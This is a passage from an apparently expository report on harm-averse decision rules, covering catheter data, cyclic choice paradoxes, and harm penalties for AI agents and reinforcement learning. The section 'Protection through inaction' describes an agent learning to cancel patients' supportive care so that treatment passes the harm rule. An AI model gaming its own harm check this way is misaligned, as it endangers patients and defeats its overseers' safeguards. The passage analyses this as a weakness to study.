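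Ben-Michael and colleagues treated 30-day survival as the good outcome and no catheter as the default action. After adjusting for 66 medical and social characteristics, they estimated that the catheter raises mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. They set the gain from saving a patient at 1 and varied the loss from killing one between 0.5 and 2, so λ ranged from −0.5 to 1.

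The first rules used only two facts about a patient: the estimated probability of surviving two months, and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. Patients got the catheter if their survival probability was below a cut-off, which could differ between those with and without an order. With equal weights on harm and benefit, the learned rule gave the catheter only to patients who had no order and a survival probability below 50%.

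The catheter also seemed to help patients with no order and a survival probability above 80%, but a rule with a single cut-off can't include them without also including everyone in between. Part of what this rule gives up is therefore due to its simplicity, not to caution.

As the loss from harm rose above 1, the cut-off under the worst-case rule fell until nobody got the catheter. The regret rule also became stricter, but at a loss of 2 it still recommended the catheter for some patients with a low chance of survival.

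For losses below 1, Ben-Michael and colleagues replaced the worst-case rule with the less cautious rule that compares each policy with always treating. At a loss of 0.5, this rule assigned the catheter to almost everyone without a do-not-resuscitate order and to most patients with one, although the catheter raises mortality on average. The regret rule still assigned it to no patients with such an order.

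### What the learned rules could cost patients

Ben-Michael and colleagues also learned decision trees that ask up to three questions in a row, using the ten medical characteristics that best predicted the catheter's effect. For each tree, they estimated the largest possible share of patients whom it harms and the largest possible share whom it fails to help:

| Policy | Harms at most | Fails to help at most | Expected mortality |
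|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter for almost nobody | Almost 0% | 25% | In between |
| Tree with equal weights | 6% | Just over 18% | Lowest |
| Catheter for almost everybody | 30% | Almost 0% | Highest |

A plot in the *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”* shows expected mortality of about 29% to 33% for a simpler class of rules.

The share of patients helped minus the share harmed equals the average effect, which is a loss of 4.5 points. So if the catheter harms 30% of patients, it must help about 25%. Both figures come from the most harmful coupling. Under the least harmful one, the catheter would help far fewer patients, so a policy of using it on nobody would deny far fewer patients a benefit.

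The same identity shows what is lost through caution. Compared with using the catheter on nobody, the tree with equal weights lowers the largest possible share of patients it fails to help by 7 percentage points, from 25% to 18%, and harms at most 6%. The difference between 7 and 6 is the tree's effect on survival, roughly one more patient saved in every hundred. A doctor who never uses the catheter forgoes that gain to avoid harming at most 6% of patients.

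In the worst case, treating the patients this tree selects saves only about seven lives for every six lost. Judged as a single group, these patients would fail the worst-case rule once λ exceeded about 0.2. A doctor who could identify those who benefit most might still treat some of them at a higher λ.

Even the gain of one patient in a hundred may be an overestimate, because Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same scores to choose the trees and to evaluate them. The trees may partly reflect chance patterns in these patients.

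### Doubts about the catheter's effect

All these figures assume that the records contain every characteristic that affected both the doctors' decisions and survival. If doctors gave catheters to patients who looked sicker than their records suggest, the estimated survival rate with a catheter is too low. For patients with p0 + p1 above 1, this lowers the estimated average effect and raises H_high. At λ = 1, underestimating that survival rate by 4.5 points would lower the worst-case value of using the catheter by 9 points.

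In the raw data, 38.0% of patients with a catheter died within 30 days, compared with 30.6% of the others. *confoundvis* (2026) gives an adjusted difference of 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 8.9. Recorded characteristics therefore explain part of the raw 7.4-point difference, and unrecorded ones may explain more.

Studies that test for hidden factors disagree about how much they matter. Connors and colleagues considered their result robust to them. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) finds that the result holds if hidden factors affected about 5% of patients, and leaves medical experts to judge whether that is enough. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) finds the result more fragile. The data would be compatible with no effect on 30-day survival if a hidden factor could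 change a patient's odds of getting a catheter by only 15 to 20%.

Other researchers have tried to correct for hidden factors by using four blood measurements as proxies. In *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020), this correction makes the catheter look considerably more harmful than the standard adjustment does. In *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026), which uses the same measurements, the estimated rise in mortality is 4.3 points, less than the 6.1 points from an earlier analysis that assumed no hidden factors.

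Randomised trials are better evidence about the average effect. *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care* (Rajaram, Desai and colleagues, 2013), a review for Cochrane, which evaluates medical research, concluded from high-quality evidence that the catheter does not change mortality. Its use in several settings has fallen by about 90%, according to *Pulmonary artery catheters or central venous catheters for cardiac surgery*. The patients in the trials may have differed from those in the 1996 study, but hidden factors are a simpler explanation for a gap of 4.5 points.

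If the average effect is zero for every kind of patient, both the worst-case rule and the regret rule reject the catheter at any positive λ, and rejecting it causes no extra deaths on average. The study therefore shows how the rules behave, but it is a poor guide to who should have a catheter.

### What an assessor should check

Anyone approving a learned rule should first check that the outcome matches its label. One public copy of the catheter data has a column described as 30-day survival, but *confoundvis* shows that it records survival over the whole follow-up period. During that period, 64.9% of patients died, almost twice as many as in the first 30 days.

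If the data do not come from a randomised trial, the assessor should ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the rule's recommendations, and compare that strength with that of the strongest recorded factors. Checking only the average effect is not enough, because a hidden factor too weak to reverse the average effect may still reverse the decision for some groups. *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) offers a method with guarantees that allow for hidden factors and unrepresentative samples. These guarantees limit the risk of bad outcomes under a policy, which is not the same as counterfactual harm.

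The next check is overlap, meaning that each action was given to some people of every kind. If only 2% of one kind of patient were treated, each treated patient stands in for 50 people, and a single death can change the recommendation for the whole group. An assessor should ask for the range of estimated treatment chances and for the results without the most extreme cases. In the retirement survey, Zhang and colleagues set any estimated chance below 5% or above 95% to those limits. This keeps a few people from dominating the result, but it can't make up for a lack of similar people who received the other action.

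The assessor should also check how the rule changes with λ. An assessor who looks at only one value can miss a sudden shift like the one in the retirement survey, where the recommended share fell from 80% to 20% over a narrow range of weights. Zhang and colleagues advise examining the whole range of plausible weights, especially where small changes alter many decisions. If most recommendations stay the same across that range, nobody has to agree on an exact λ.

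Another useful figure is the share of people for whom the harm range changes the decision, meaning that acting is better than the default at H_low but worse at H_high. In the earlier example, treatment raises survival from 50% to 90% in one half of the population and from 50% to 70% in the other. At λ = 0.5, acting is better for everyone in every compatible model. At λ = 1, the decision for the second half depends on the coupling, and at λ = 5 the decision for everyone does. The choice between the worst-case rule and the regret rule hardly matters if the share is small. If it is large, that choice and any assumptions about the coupling determine most of the decisions, and the designer should have to defend them.

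Finally, the assessor should ask how much average benefit the rule gives up compared with the best rule at λ = 0. The developer should calculate this on people whose data were not used to learn either rule, and report a confidence interval. The benefit given up depends only on the success rates, so it can be estimated precisely from good data, whereas the harm avoided is known only as a range.

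## Choosing among several actions without contradiction

Most of the rules so far compare one alternative with the default. Doctors often have several treatments to choose from, and a rule that works well for two actions can give odd results for three. Some critics argue that any penalty for harm leads to contradictory choices.

### What the worst-case rule does with several treatments

When outcomes are either good or bad, the worst-case rule gives each alternative a the value

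pa − λ × min(p0, 1 − pa)

and chooses the action with the highest value. The default is worth p0. A higher pa raises the first term and can only shrink the penalty, so the value always rises with pa. Each extra percentage point of success adds one point of value when pa is below 1 − p0, and 1 + λ points when it is above.

At any positive λ, the rule therefore ranks the alternatives by success rate alone. Harm aversion affects only whether the rule leaves the default. A doctor needs to check only the alternative with the highest success rate, because if the rule rejects that one in favor of the default, it rejects all the others too.

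Suppose a third treatment in the running example saves 81% of patients. The rule prefers it to treatment 1 at any λ. But a doctor who knew that treatment 1 harms nobody and that the new treatment harms 19% would prefer treatment 1 once λ exceeded about 0.05. For the same reason, the rule can't distinguish between treatments 1 and 2, since it scores both at 0.8 − 0.2λ. Assuming non-negative dependence for every alternative doesn't help, because the upper limit on harm, p0(1 − pa), also falls as pa rises.

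When outcomes are numerical, the ranking can change with λ. In Scauda and colleagues' example without stochastic dominance, the current action is worth 0.6, the intermediate action 1 − 0.3λ, and the action with the best average 1.2 − 0.6λ. The rule chooses the action with the best average when λ is below 2/3, the intermediate action when λ is between 2/3 and 4/3, and the current action when λ is above 4/3.

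Burdens that differ between actions have a similar effect. Suppose one treatment saves 80% of patients and places no burden on them. A second saves 90% but places a burden of 0.15 on each patient, which the designer subtracts without counting it as harm. The treatments are worth 0.8 − 0.2λ and 0.75 − 0.1λ. The rule chooses the first when λ is below 0.5 and the second when λ is between 0.5 and 2.5.

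The ranking also fails if the doctor knows more about one treatment than about another. The clot-dissolving treatment described earlier saves 80% of patients and can harm at most 5%, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.05λ. This is more than treatment 2 at any positive λ and, once λ exceeds 0.5, more than an ordinary treatment that saves 85%. A doctor who wants the worst-case rule to favour treatment 1 over treatment 2 needs evidence of this kind.

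Information about groups can play the same role if a hospital must choose one treatment for everyone. In the earlier example of mild and severe cases, the treatment saves 80% of patients overall and can harm at most 10%. Another treatment that saved 70% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones would also save 80% overall, but it could harm up to 20%. A hospital that can treat the two groups differently would again rank treatments by success rate within each group.

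### How an extra option changes the regret rule

The worst-case value of an action depends only on that action and the default, so adding or removing other actions doesn't reorder the rest. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that a general form of maximin has this property and that minimising regret does not.

Suppose that two models are compatible with the data, and actions A, B and C have the following payoffs:

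| Action | Payoff in model 1 | Payoff in model 2 | Largest regret if only A and B are available | Largest regret if C is also available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 11 | – | 10 |

With only A and B available, the regret rule chooses A. Adding C makes the rule choose B, although nothing about A or B has changed, because C does so well in model 2 that the regret of choosing A there rises from 5 to 11. With only B and C available, the rule chooses C, whose largest regret is then 4, so B is chosen from all three despite losing to each of the others in a pair. Maximin chooses B over A whether or not C is available.

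The same thing happens in the running example. At λ = 2, a hospital that follows the regret rule and has only treatment 1 uses that treatment. Suppose treatment 2 becomes available, with identical trial results. In one compatible model, treatment 1 harms 20% of patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. Treatment 1 is worth 0.4 and treatment 2 is worth 0.8, so choosing treatment 1 has a regret of 0.4. Choosing treatment 2 has the same regret if the harms are swapped. Using neither treatment has a regret of at most 0.3, so under the rule the hospital now withholds both, and 50% of patients die instead of 20%.

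In general, let p1 be the success rate of the best alternative and p2 that of the next best, or p0 if that is higher. When p1 is above p0, the regret rule leaves the default if and only if

(p1 − p0) + (p1 − p2) ≥ λ × H_high,

where H_high is the largest possible harm of the best alternative. With no serious competitor, this is the midpoint rule. With an equally successful competitor, it is the worst-case rule. In the running example, the largest acceptable λ falls from 3 to 2.5 if a treatment with 60% survival joins treatment 1, and to 1.5 if a treatment with 80% survival does.

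Randomising removes the worst of this behaviour. At λ = 2, a hospital that is allowed to assign treatments by lottery gives half of its patients treatment 1 and the other half treatment 2. The largest regret is then 0.2, and nobody goes untreated.

The regret rule violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that an option nobody chooses should not affect the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, someone can always make it the regret rule's choice by adding a suitably designed option. They warn that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses between their projects, and note that the operator of Britain's electricity grid uses minimax regret to decide which network projects to start.

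A different formula for combining regrets would not solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, a continuous rule that never ranks larger regrets as better can satisfy the requirement only if it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. To use such a rule, the hospital would have to assign probabilities to the compatible models.

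Not everyone thinks the requirement is reasonable here. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that choices meant to hold up under ignorance necessarily depend on context and may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of this requirement to identify when a decision-maker perceives ambiguity. The regret rule does satisfy a weaker requirement, which Anderson and Zachary take from Stoye's axioms. If, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one, adding the new option can't change the choice among the old ones. A hospital can therefore ignore any treatment that would not be the best choice in any compatible model, but it can't ignore treatment 2, which would be the best choice in at least one.

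### The tuberculosis argument

The regret rule's dependence on the menu comes from not knowing the coupling. Sawant and Stensrud argue that choices based on counterfactual harm can be inconsistent whatever the coupling. Their argument has four premises:

1. A treatment harms a patient who does worse on it than on standard care, and benefits a patient who does better, however small the difference.
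2. A doctor should switch to a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms.
3. After a switch, the new treatment becomes standard care and the basis for the next comparison.
4. Preferences between treatments should be transitive, so if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C should be at least as good as A.

They then describe a hypothetical group of patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. The outcomes run from worst to best:

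| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm only patients who develop resistance but would otherwise have kept latent tuberculosis. These are between a third and a half of all patients, and everyone else benefits, so the doctor switches to strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients compared with strong ones, so the doctor switches to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients compared with no treatment. The doctor has followed the rule at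 both steps and reached a treatment that is worse than no treatment under the same rule.

This result holds under every coupling, although under the most extreme ones some of the comparisons are ties. Sawant and Stensrud trace it to the premise that the size of gains and losses doesn't matter, so escaping death counts no more than avoiding side effects. When outcomes are binary, every gain is the same size. If harm and benefit also have equal weight, the rule reduces to comparing success rates, and no cycle can occur.

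The harm-penalised utility does not use that premise, because it measures gains and losses by size. Suppose a doctor keeps updating the default, as in the argument, but switches treatments only if the average gain in utility is at least λ times the harm. With a positive λ, every switch that harms anyone must raise average utility, so a series of such switches can't lead back to its starting point. Approved switches also can't lead to a treatment that the doctor would have refused directly, because moving straight from A to C does no more harm than moving from A to B and then from B to C. The same reasoning applies to worst-case harm. In the tuberculosis example, if the outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, and the doctor refuses every switch between them.

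The argument also depends on moving the default, whereas Richens and colleagues measure the harm of every action against one fixed default. Each action then has a single value, and single values can't form a cycle. Even Sawant and Stensrud's rule of counting patients gives a consistent order if the default stays fixed. Leaving aside ties, the results are:

| Fixed default | Best | Middle | Worst |
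|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Strong antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics |
| Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics | No treatment |
| Weak antibiotics | No treatment | Weak antibiotics | Strong antibiotics |

Each ranking is consistent, but which treatment ranks first depends on the choice of default. Fixing the default therefore removes the inconsistency but does not show which treatment the patients should get.

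### Russian roulette and money pumps

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) raise a different objection in *Russian roulette*. They argue that if a decision rule is incoherent, it should be possible to construct either a "money pump", a series of trades that a person willingly accepts but that leaves them worse off, or another scenario in which the rule recommends something absurd. They construct a scenario of the second kind.

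A player must fire one of two guns, which kill independently with probabilities 1/6 and 1/7. The default is the more dangerous gun. Switching to the safer gun has a 6/42 chance of saving the player and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would otherwise have lived. If harm counts twice as much as benefit (λ = 1), the harm outweighs the benefit, and the player should keep the more dangerous gun under the rule. Under independence, this is the result whenever λ exceeds 0.2. Under the worst-case rule, it is the result whenever λ exceeds 1/6.

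This is a bad recommendation, but it doesn't expose the player to a money pump. With a fixed default, each gun has one value, so nobody can take the player's money by charging to swap the guns back and forth.

A money pump exists for a doctor who updates the default and has a negative λ. In the model with three hidden traits, switching between treatments 1 and 2 in either direction harms 16% of patients and benefits another 16%. At λ = −0.5, the doctor values each switch at 0.08. A supplier could charge slightly less than that for a switch to treatment 2, charge the same for the switch back, and repeat the cycle indefinitely. A doctor with a positive λ would refuse the first offer.

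Gelman and Mikhaeil still think a harm penalty can make sense in some cases, such as a choice between two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The current antidote fails in the one-sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the alternative fails in the one-seventh with another, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but here switching would kill particular people whom the current antidote would save.

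To separate the two cases, they propose stochastic potential outcomes, which give each person a probability of survival under each action instead of a fixed outcome. Switching guns raises every player's probability from 5/6 to 6/7, so it harms nobody. With the antidotes, genes still determine who survives, so the harm remains.

Applying this to treatment 2 requires deciding which differences between patients are fixed traits and which are chance. If recovering without treatment and having an allergic reaction are both chance events, the treatment raises everyone's probability of survival from 50% to 80%, and the harm is zero. If robustness is a fixed trait and only the allergic reaction is chance, robust patients' probability of survival falls from 100% to 80%, and the expected harm is 10%. Both cases would produce the same trial results.

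Koch and colleagues object that the proposal does not determine a single rule, because a penalty defined for people who certainly live or die can be extended to probabilities in many ways. One formula recommends the safer gun, but another, which multiplies the probabilities, again recommends the more dangerous one, even though the two formulas agree whenever outcomes are certain. Koch and colleagues also prove that with two actions, under mild conditions, a rule that uses only the success rates in this way makes the same recommendation as some rule that ignores counterfactuals, so the harm penalty has no effect of its own.

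They also argue that the original recommendation isn't always absurd. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would commit no new crime if released, compared with 6/7 if a judge imposed cash bail. If the outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and cause it for about 12%. A judge who puts more weight on harm the state causes might reasonably choose release. But cash bail also burdens people whose behaviour it doesn't change, which could explain much of the judge's reluctance without any special weight on harm.

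### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues' main reply concerns what a preference is a preference between. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person maximises expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
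- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference.

Economists usually apply these axioms to the probabilities of actual outcomes. Treatments 1 and 2 both give an 80% chance of survival, so described this way they are the same option, and nobody could consistently prefer one to the other.

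Koch and colleagues apply the axioms to a longer description, which lists the chosen action, the patient's characteristics and the outcomes the patient would have under every action. The two treatments then differ, because some patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived untreated. The original theorem also applies to these descriptions, so preferences over them satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some utility that may depend on all the potential outcomes, such as the harm-penalised utility. Ignoring what would have happened under other actions requires an additional axiom, which a person can reject without contradiction.

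In the tuberculosis example, Koch and colleagues treat choosing weak antibiotics over strong ones and choosing weak antibiotics over no treatment as different options, because the two involve different sets of potential outcomes. So the three choices do not form a cycle.

This may not satisfy a doctor who has to pick one treatment, because the treatments are still ranked in a cycle. Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons can produce such cycles. They prove that a comparison that treats its two options alike avoids cycles under every coupling only if it effectively ignores the coupling. They recommend evaluating all the treatments together with a single utility and a single coupling, for example by fixing the default. This always gives a transitive order.

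The reply succeeds when the coupling is known, because every policy then has one expected value and a harm penalty with a fixed default produces neither cycles nor money pumps. The axioms do not show that the penalty is wise, and the player with the two guns still has a better option than the one the rule recommends. Koch and colleagues leave such judgements to the decision-maker.

### What remains open when only bounds are available

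The theorem ranks combinations of a policy and a coupling, but a doctor with trial results can choose only the policy. If the objective is not additive, as with a harm penalty, the doctor needs a further principle for choosing a policy when several models are compatible with the results. None of the usual principles satisfies every requirement without adding information that the trial doesn't contain.

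One cautious principle is to prefer one action to another only if it is better in every compatible model. This satisfies transitivity and independence, but it leaves some actions unranked. At λ = 1, treatments 1 and 2 are both better than no treatment in every model, but each is better than the other in some models. A doctor following this principle would therefore treat the patient but could not use it to choose between the two treatments. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an approach based on bounds may give no recommendation, and that adding treatments often makes this problem worse.

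The worst-case rule always gives a ranking, but it violates the independence axiom. Suppose laboratory tests show that one of the two treatments harms 20% of patients and the other harms nobody, but not which. At λ = 2, each treatment has a worst-case value of 0.4, so the doctor prefers no treatment, worth 0.5, to either. But if the hospital assigns the treatments by coin flip, the average harm is 10% in both models, and the lottery is worth 0.6. The doctor therefore rejects each treatment but accepts an equal mixture of them, which the axiom forbids. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that maximin satisfies only a weaker axiom, which covers mixing with an option whose outcome is the same in every state.

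Assigning probabilities to the compatible models would satisfy all these requirements. Anderson and Zachary observe that any rule that does not imply such probabilities will break some axiom one might want rational choice to satisfy. But the trial can't supply these probabilities, so someone who refuses to guess them has to decide which inconsistency matters least. A planner who receives proposals from competing firms has a strong reason to avoid the regret rule, because the firms can influence the menu. The worst-case rule violates independence, but that matters less to a doctor who would never assign treatments by lottery.

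Decision rules can also be inconsistent over time. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study rules that someone chooses before seeing any data to minimise the largest possible regret or maximise the worst possible payoff. After seeing the data, a reasonable person may want to abandon the choice that such a rule prescribes. The rule typically prescribes what someone would choose if they started with the probabilities that make the problem hardest and then updated them. These probabilities come from the mathematics of the problem and may not resemble the person's beliefs.

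Lim and Park suggest first deciding how to choose an action once the data have arrived, for instance by taking the worst case over a confidence region, and then planning on that basis. This requires a view about which trial results are likely, but no probabilities for the couplings. A regulator that publishes its approval rule in advance could later want to break that commitment. Lim and Park give the example of an agency that rejects a drug even though the trial results meet every condition it had announced. A hospital that applies the worst-case rule to finished trials avoids this problem because it has made no earlier commitment.

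## What protection an AI decision-maker gets

An AI agent that follows the worst-case rule gives its users the same guarantee as a doctor who follows it. Whenever the agent departs from the default action, its choice does at least 1 + λ units of good for each unit of harm in every compatible model, averaged over the people it serves. Any one of them may still be harmed. The guarantee also depends on four premises: the agent has the right outcome probabilities for each action, it measures utility as its users would, the default action is sensible, and the world stays as it was when the agent was learning.

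### How the promise fails

Richens and colleagues concede that harm aversion does not solve established AI safety problems. A harm-averse agent can still have a wrong model of the world, fail in unfamiliar conditions, handle risk badly or do damage while it explores.

Errors in the outcome probabilities weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent with λ = 1 estimates that 80% of patients survive with treatment, but only 60% do, because its records are missing some early deaths. Without treatment, 50% survive. The agent treats everyone, since the estimated average effect of 0.3 exceeds the penalty of 0.2. But the true average effect is 0.1 and the treatment could harm 40% of patients, so the guaranteed ratio of benefit to harm is 1.25 instead of 2. Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can cause similar errors, and Richens and colleagues assume there are no such differences.

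An agent could run its own experiment, but people may come to harm while it learns. To estimate a survival rate of 80% to within 3 percentage points, it would need to treat about 700 patients, and in the worst case the treatment would harm 140 of them. The rule can't protect these patients, because the agent needs the survival rates before it can apply the rule.

An agent with the wrong utility function can miss harm entirely. One that valued only survival would count treatment 1 as harmless even if it blinded a tenth of patients.

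The guarantee can also fail after training. Suppose an agent learns in a hospital with the usual survival rates and then moves to one with milder cases, where 90% survive untreated and 80% survive on the treatment. If the agent keeps treating everyone, it harms at least 10% of patients and helps at most 10%, and harm exceeds benefit in every model compatible with these rates. An agent that measured the new rates would stop. But measuring the rates again is not always enough, because the coupling can change while the survival rates stay the same.

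### Agents that score only actual outcomes

Most AI systems learn from a score, such as a reward, a penalty or a human rating, that depends on the situation, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call such scores factual objectives. A designer might hope to build harm aversion into the score, for example by having human raters mark a death on treatment 2 lower than a death on treatment 1. In the model with three hidden traits, an agent trained on these marks would correctly choose treatment 1.

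An agent causes needless harm if another action has at least the same expected utility and does less harm. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that, for any factual objective, there is a changed environment in which maximising that objective can cause needless harm, no matter how long the agent retrains there.

The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and the user must prefer the best outcome under any of these actions to the worst outcome under any other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would not meet this condition.

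In one illustration, an AI assistant manages Alice's medical care. Its score includes feedback from Alice and her clinicians, who penalise harmful actions. The assistant appears safe, so its developers deploy it widely. The theorem implies that some change in how treatments affect patients would still make the assistant's highest-scoring policy needlessly harmful.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

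The proof starts from a model in which the potential outcomes under different actions are independent. In the running example, each treatment then harms 10% of patients. Richens and colleagues change only the coupling between treatment 1 and no treatment, lowering the harm in one new model and raising it in the other. The largest possible changes give these figures:

| Action | Survival in both models | Harm in model A | Harm in model B |
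|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In model A, treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and kills nobody who would have lived untreated. In model B, treatment 1 saves everyone who would have died untreated but kills 40% of those who would have lived. An agent that must choose one of the two treatments avoids needless harm only if it chooses treatment 1 in model A and treatment 2 in model B.

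A factual objective can't make the agent choose a different treatment in each model. Each treatment's average score depends on its survival rate and on the marks raters give for surviving or dying on it, all of which are the same in both models. If the raters' marks favour treatment 1, the agent gives it in model B too and harms 20% of patients, although treatment 2 would save as many people and harm 10%. Retraining in model B makes no difference, because the agent sees the same survival rates as before.

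The theorem shows that a harmful environment exists, but not that an agent is likely to encounter one. The proof also requires that the agent cannot choose the default action. If the default were to leave patients untreated and the agent could choose it, maximizing a score that rewarded only that choice would never cause needless harm, because no action does less harm than the default.

The argument also applies to the robust rules. The worst-case rule, the regret rule and a limit on worst-case harm all use the survival rates, so each makes the same choice in both models. When treatments 1 and 2 are the only options, that choice is needlessly harmful in one of the models. A coin flip between the treatments would harm 5% of patients in model A and 15% in model B. That is at most 5 points more than the less harmful treatment, whereas a fixed choice can be 10 points more, but half of the patients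 still get the more harmful treatment.

The guarantee on the ratio of benefit to harm still holds. In model B, treatment 1 saves 50% of patients and harms 20%, a ratio of 2.5, the minimum the trial results guarantee. A robust rule therefore protects users from a poor ratio of benefit to harm, but it may still choose the more harmful of two equally effective actions.

Avoiding needless harm requires information about the coupling. Richens and colleagues point out that simulations can provide it, because factors that are usually unobserved are known in a simulation. Some software agents are in a similar position. Before changing a database, for example, an agent can apply the change to a copy and compare it with the original.

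Patients can't be copied, but Richens and colleagues see promise in neural networks that learn to predict counterfactuals. One such network generates the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. These networks may capture real medical knowledge. But if models A and B fit the training data equally well and a network's predictions match only one, that is because of the network's design and its designers' assumptions. More data of the same kind would not expose a mistake.

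### Protection through inaction

The default action harms nobody in any compatible model. With binary outcomes and no assumptions about the coupling, another action is certain to be harmless only if the default never succeeds or that action never fails. As λ increases, the worst-case rule eventually rejects every action that isn't certain to be harmless. An agent that must be certain of doing no harm will therefore almost always choose the default.

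An assistant that manages a savings account may lose little by doing nothing. In the running example, doing nothing leads to 300 more deaths per 1,000 patients, while sparing at most 200 from harm. Whether the agent counts as causing harm also depends on the default its designer chose. If treatment 1 were the default, withholding treatment would harm between 30% and 50% of patients. No treatment may be the right default for a bystander, but a system that a hospital uses to treat patients has a role closer to a doctor's.

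The protection is weaker still if the agent can influence the default. Suppose an agent running a ward can cancel supportive care, and doing so lowers survival without treatment from 50% to 10% but leaves survival with treatment at 80%. The largest possible harm from treatment then falls from 20% to 10%, and the average effect rises from 30 to 70 percentage points. The worst-case rule now accepts treatment up to λ = 7 instead of 1.5, although the treatment is no better than before. A learning algorithm could discover this strategy by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Whether the rule prevents this depends on whether cancelling the care counts as harm, which depends on how the agent measures harm over time.

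### Harm over a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make a series of decisions. The agent estimates the value of each action in each state, counting both the immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow. Richens and colleagues add a harm penalty to the standard formula, known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [R − λh + γQ(s′, a′)].

Here s is the current state, a is the action, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The harm h is the expected shortfall in immediate reward compared with what the default action would have given the same person in state s. Richens and colleagues suggest using the equation in treating major depression, where standard treatment rules provide a default, but they do not test it.

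The equation can miss delayed harm. Suppose a patient earns a reward of 1 for each month of life. A drug has no effect in the first month but destroys the liver, so the patient dies at the start of the second month whatever anyone does. The equation gives zero harm in the first month because the patient is alive with or without the drug. It gives zero again in the second because the default action can no longer save the patient, who would have lived under the default from the start. The lost month still lowers the expected reward, so the agent counts the loss once instead of 1 + λ times. The equation misses the harm from cancelling supportive care in the same way if the patients die later.

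Measuring harm step by step can also overstate it. If a treatment leaves someone 10 points better off in one month and 3 points worse off in the next, the step-by-step harm is 3, although the person is 7 points better off overall.

An alternative is to compare the agent's whole course of action with the default followed from the beginning. This counts the damaged liver and the cancelled care as harm, but it misses some harm that the step-by-step equation would count. If the agent saves a patient in the first month who would have died under the default, it could kill that patient in the second month without causing any harm by this measure, because the patient would be dead under the default anyway.

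A third method covers both cases. At each step, it compares the future in which the agent hands over to the default now with the future in which it takes one more action first. The harm of that step is the loss in total reward from the extra action. The liver damage counts as harm in the first month, and killing the rescued patient counts as harm in the second. The gains and losses at all steps add up to the difference between the agent's whole course and the default, so the losses alone are at least as large as the overall loss. Adding up the largest possible harm at each step therefore gives an upper limit on harm over the whole course.

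That limit may be far too high because the worst cases at different steps may not be able to occur together, and because gains at one step may offset losses at another, as in Yan and colleagues' example of two causal pathways. The method also requires predicting entire futures under the default, which is much harder than predicting one reward.

Limiting the share of people harmed by each decision may not keep the total share harmed low. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions about each user, and each decision harms 2% of users. The share harmed at least once could be as low as 2%, if the same users are harmed every time, or as high as 100%, if different users are harmed each time. Separate data on each decision can't distinguish these cases.

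*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the step-by-step approach with four patients who have either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each operation leaves half the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. These harm rates are averages over the two steps, so they don't show how many patients end up worse off overall.

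The paper's method needs an assumption about the coupling to calculate the harm at each step. With a normal copula, the share of people harmed is

Φ((m0 − m1)/s), where s² = σ0² + σ1² − 2ρσ0σ1.

Here m0 and m1 are the average outcomes under the reference action and the chosen action, σ0 and σ1 are the standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. If the averages are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the share of people harmed is 24% at ρ = 0, 16% at ρ = 0.5 and 1.3% at ρ = 0.9. The paper recommends trying a range of values for ρ.

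In simulations, the method reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high. The paper also applies it to data on HIV treatment, but nobody knows whom those treatments harmed, so any estimate of the harm avoided depends on the assumed correlation. Using the largest possible harm at each step would remove that assumption but would not solve the problem of delayed harm.

### Decision support that narrows the choice

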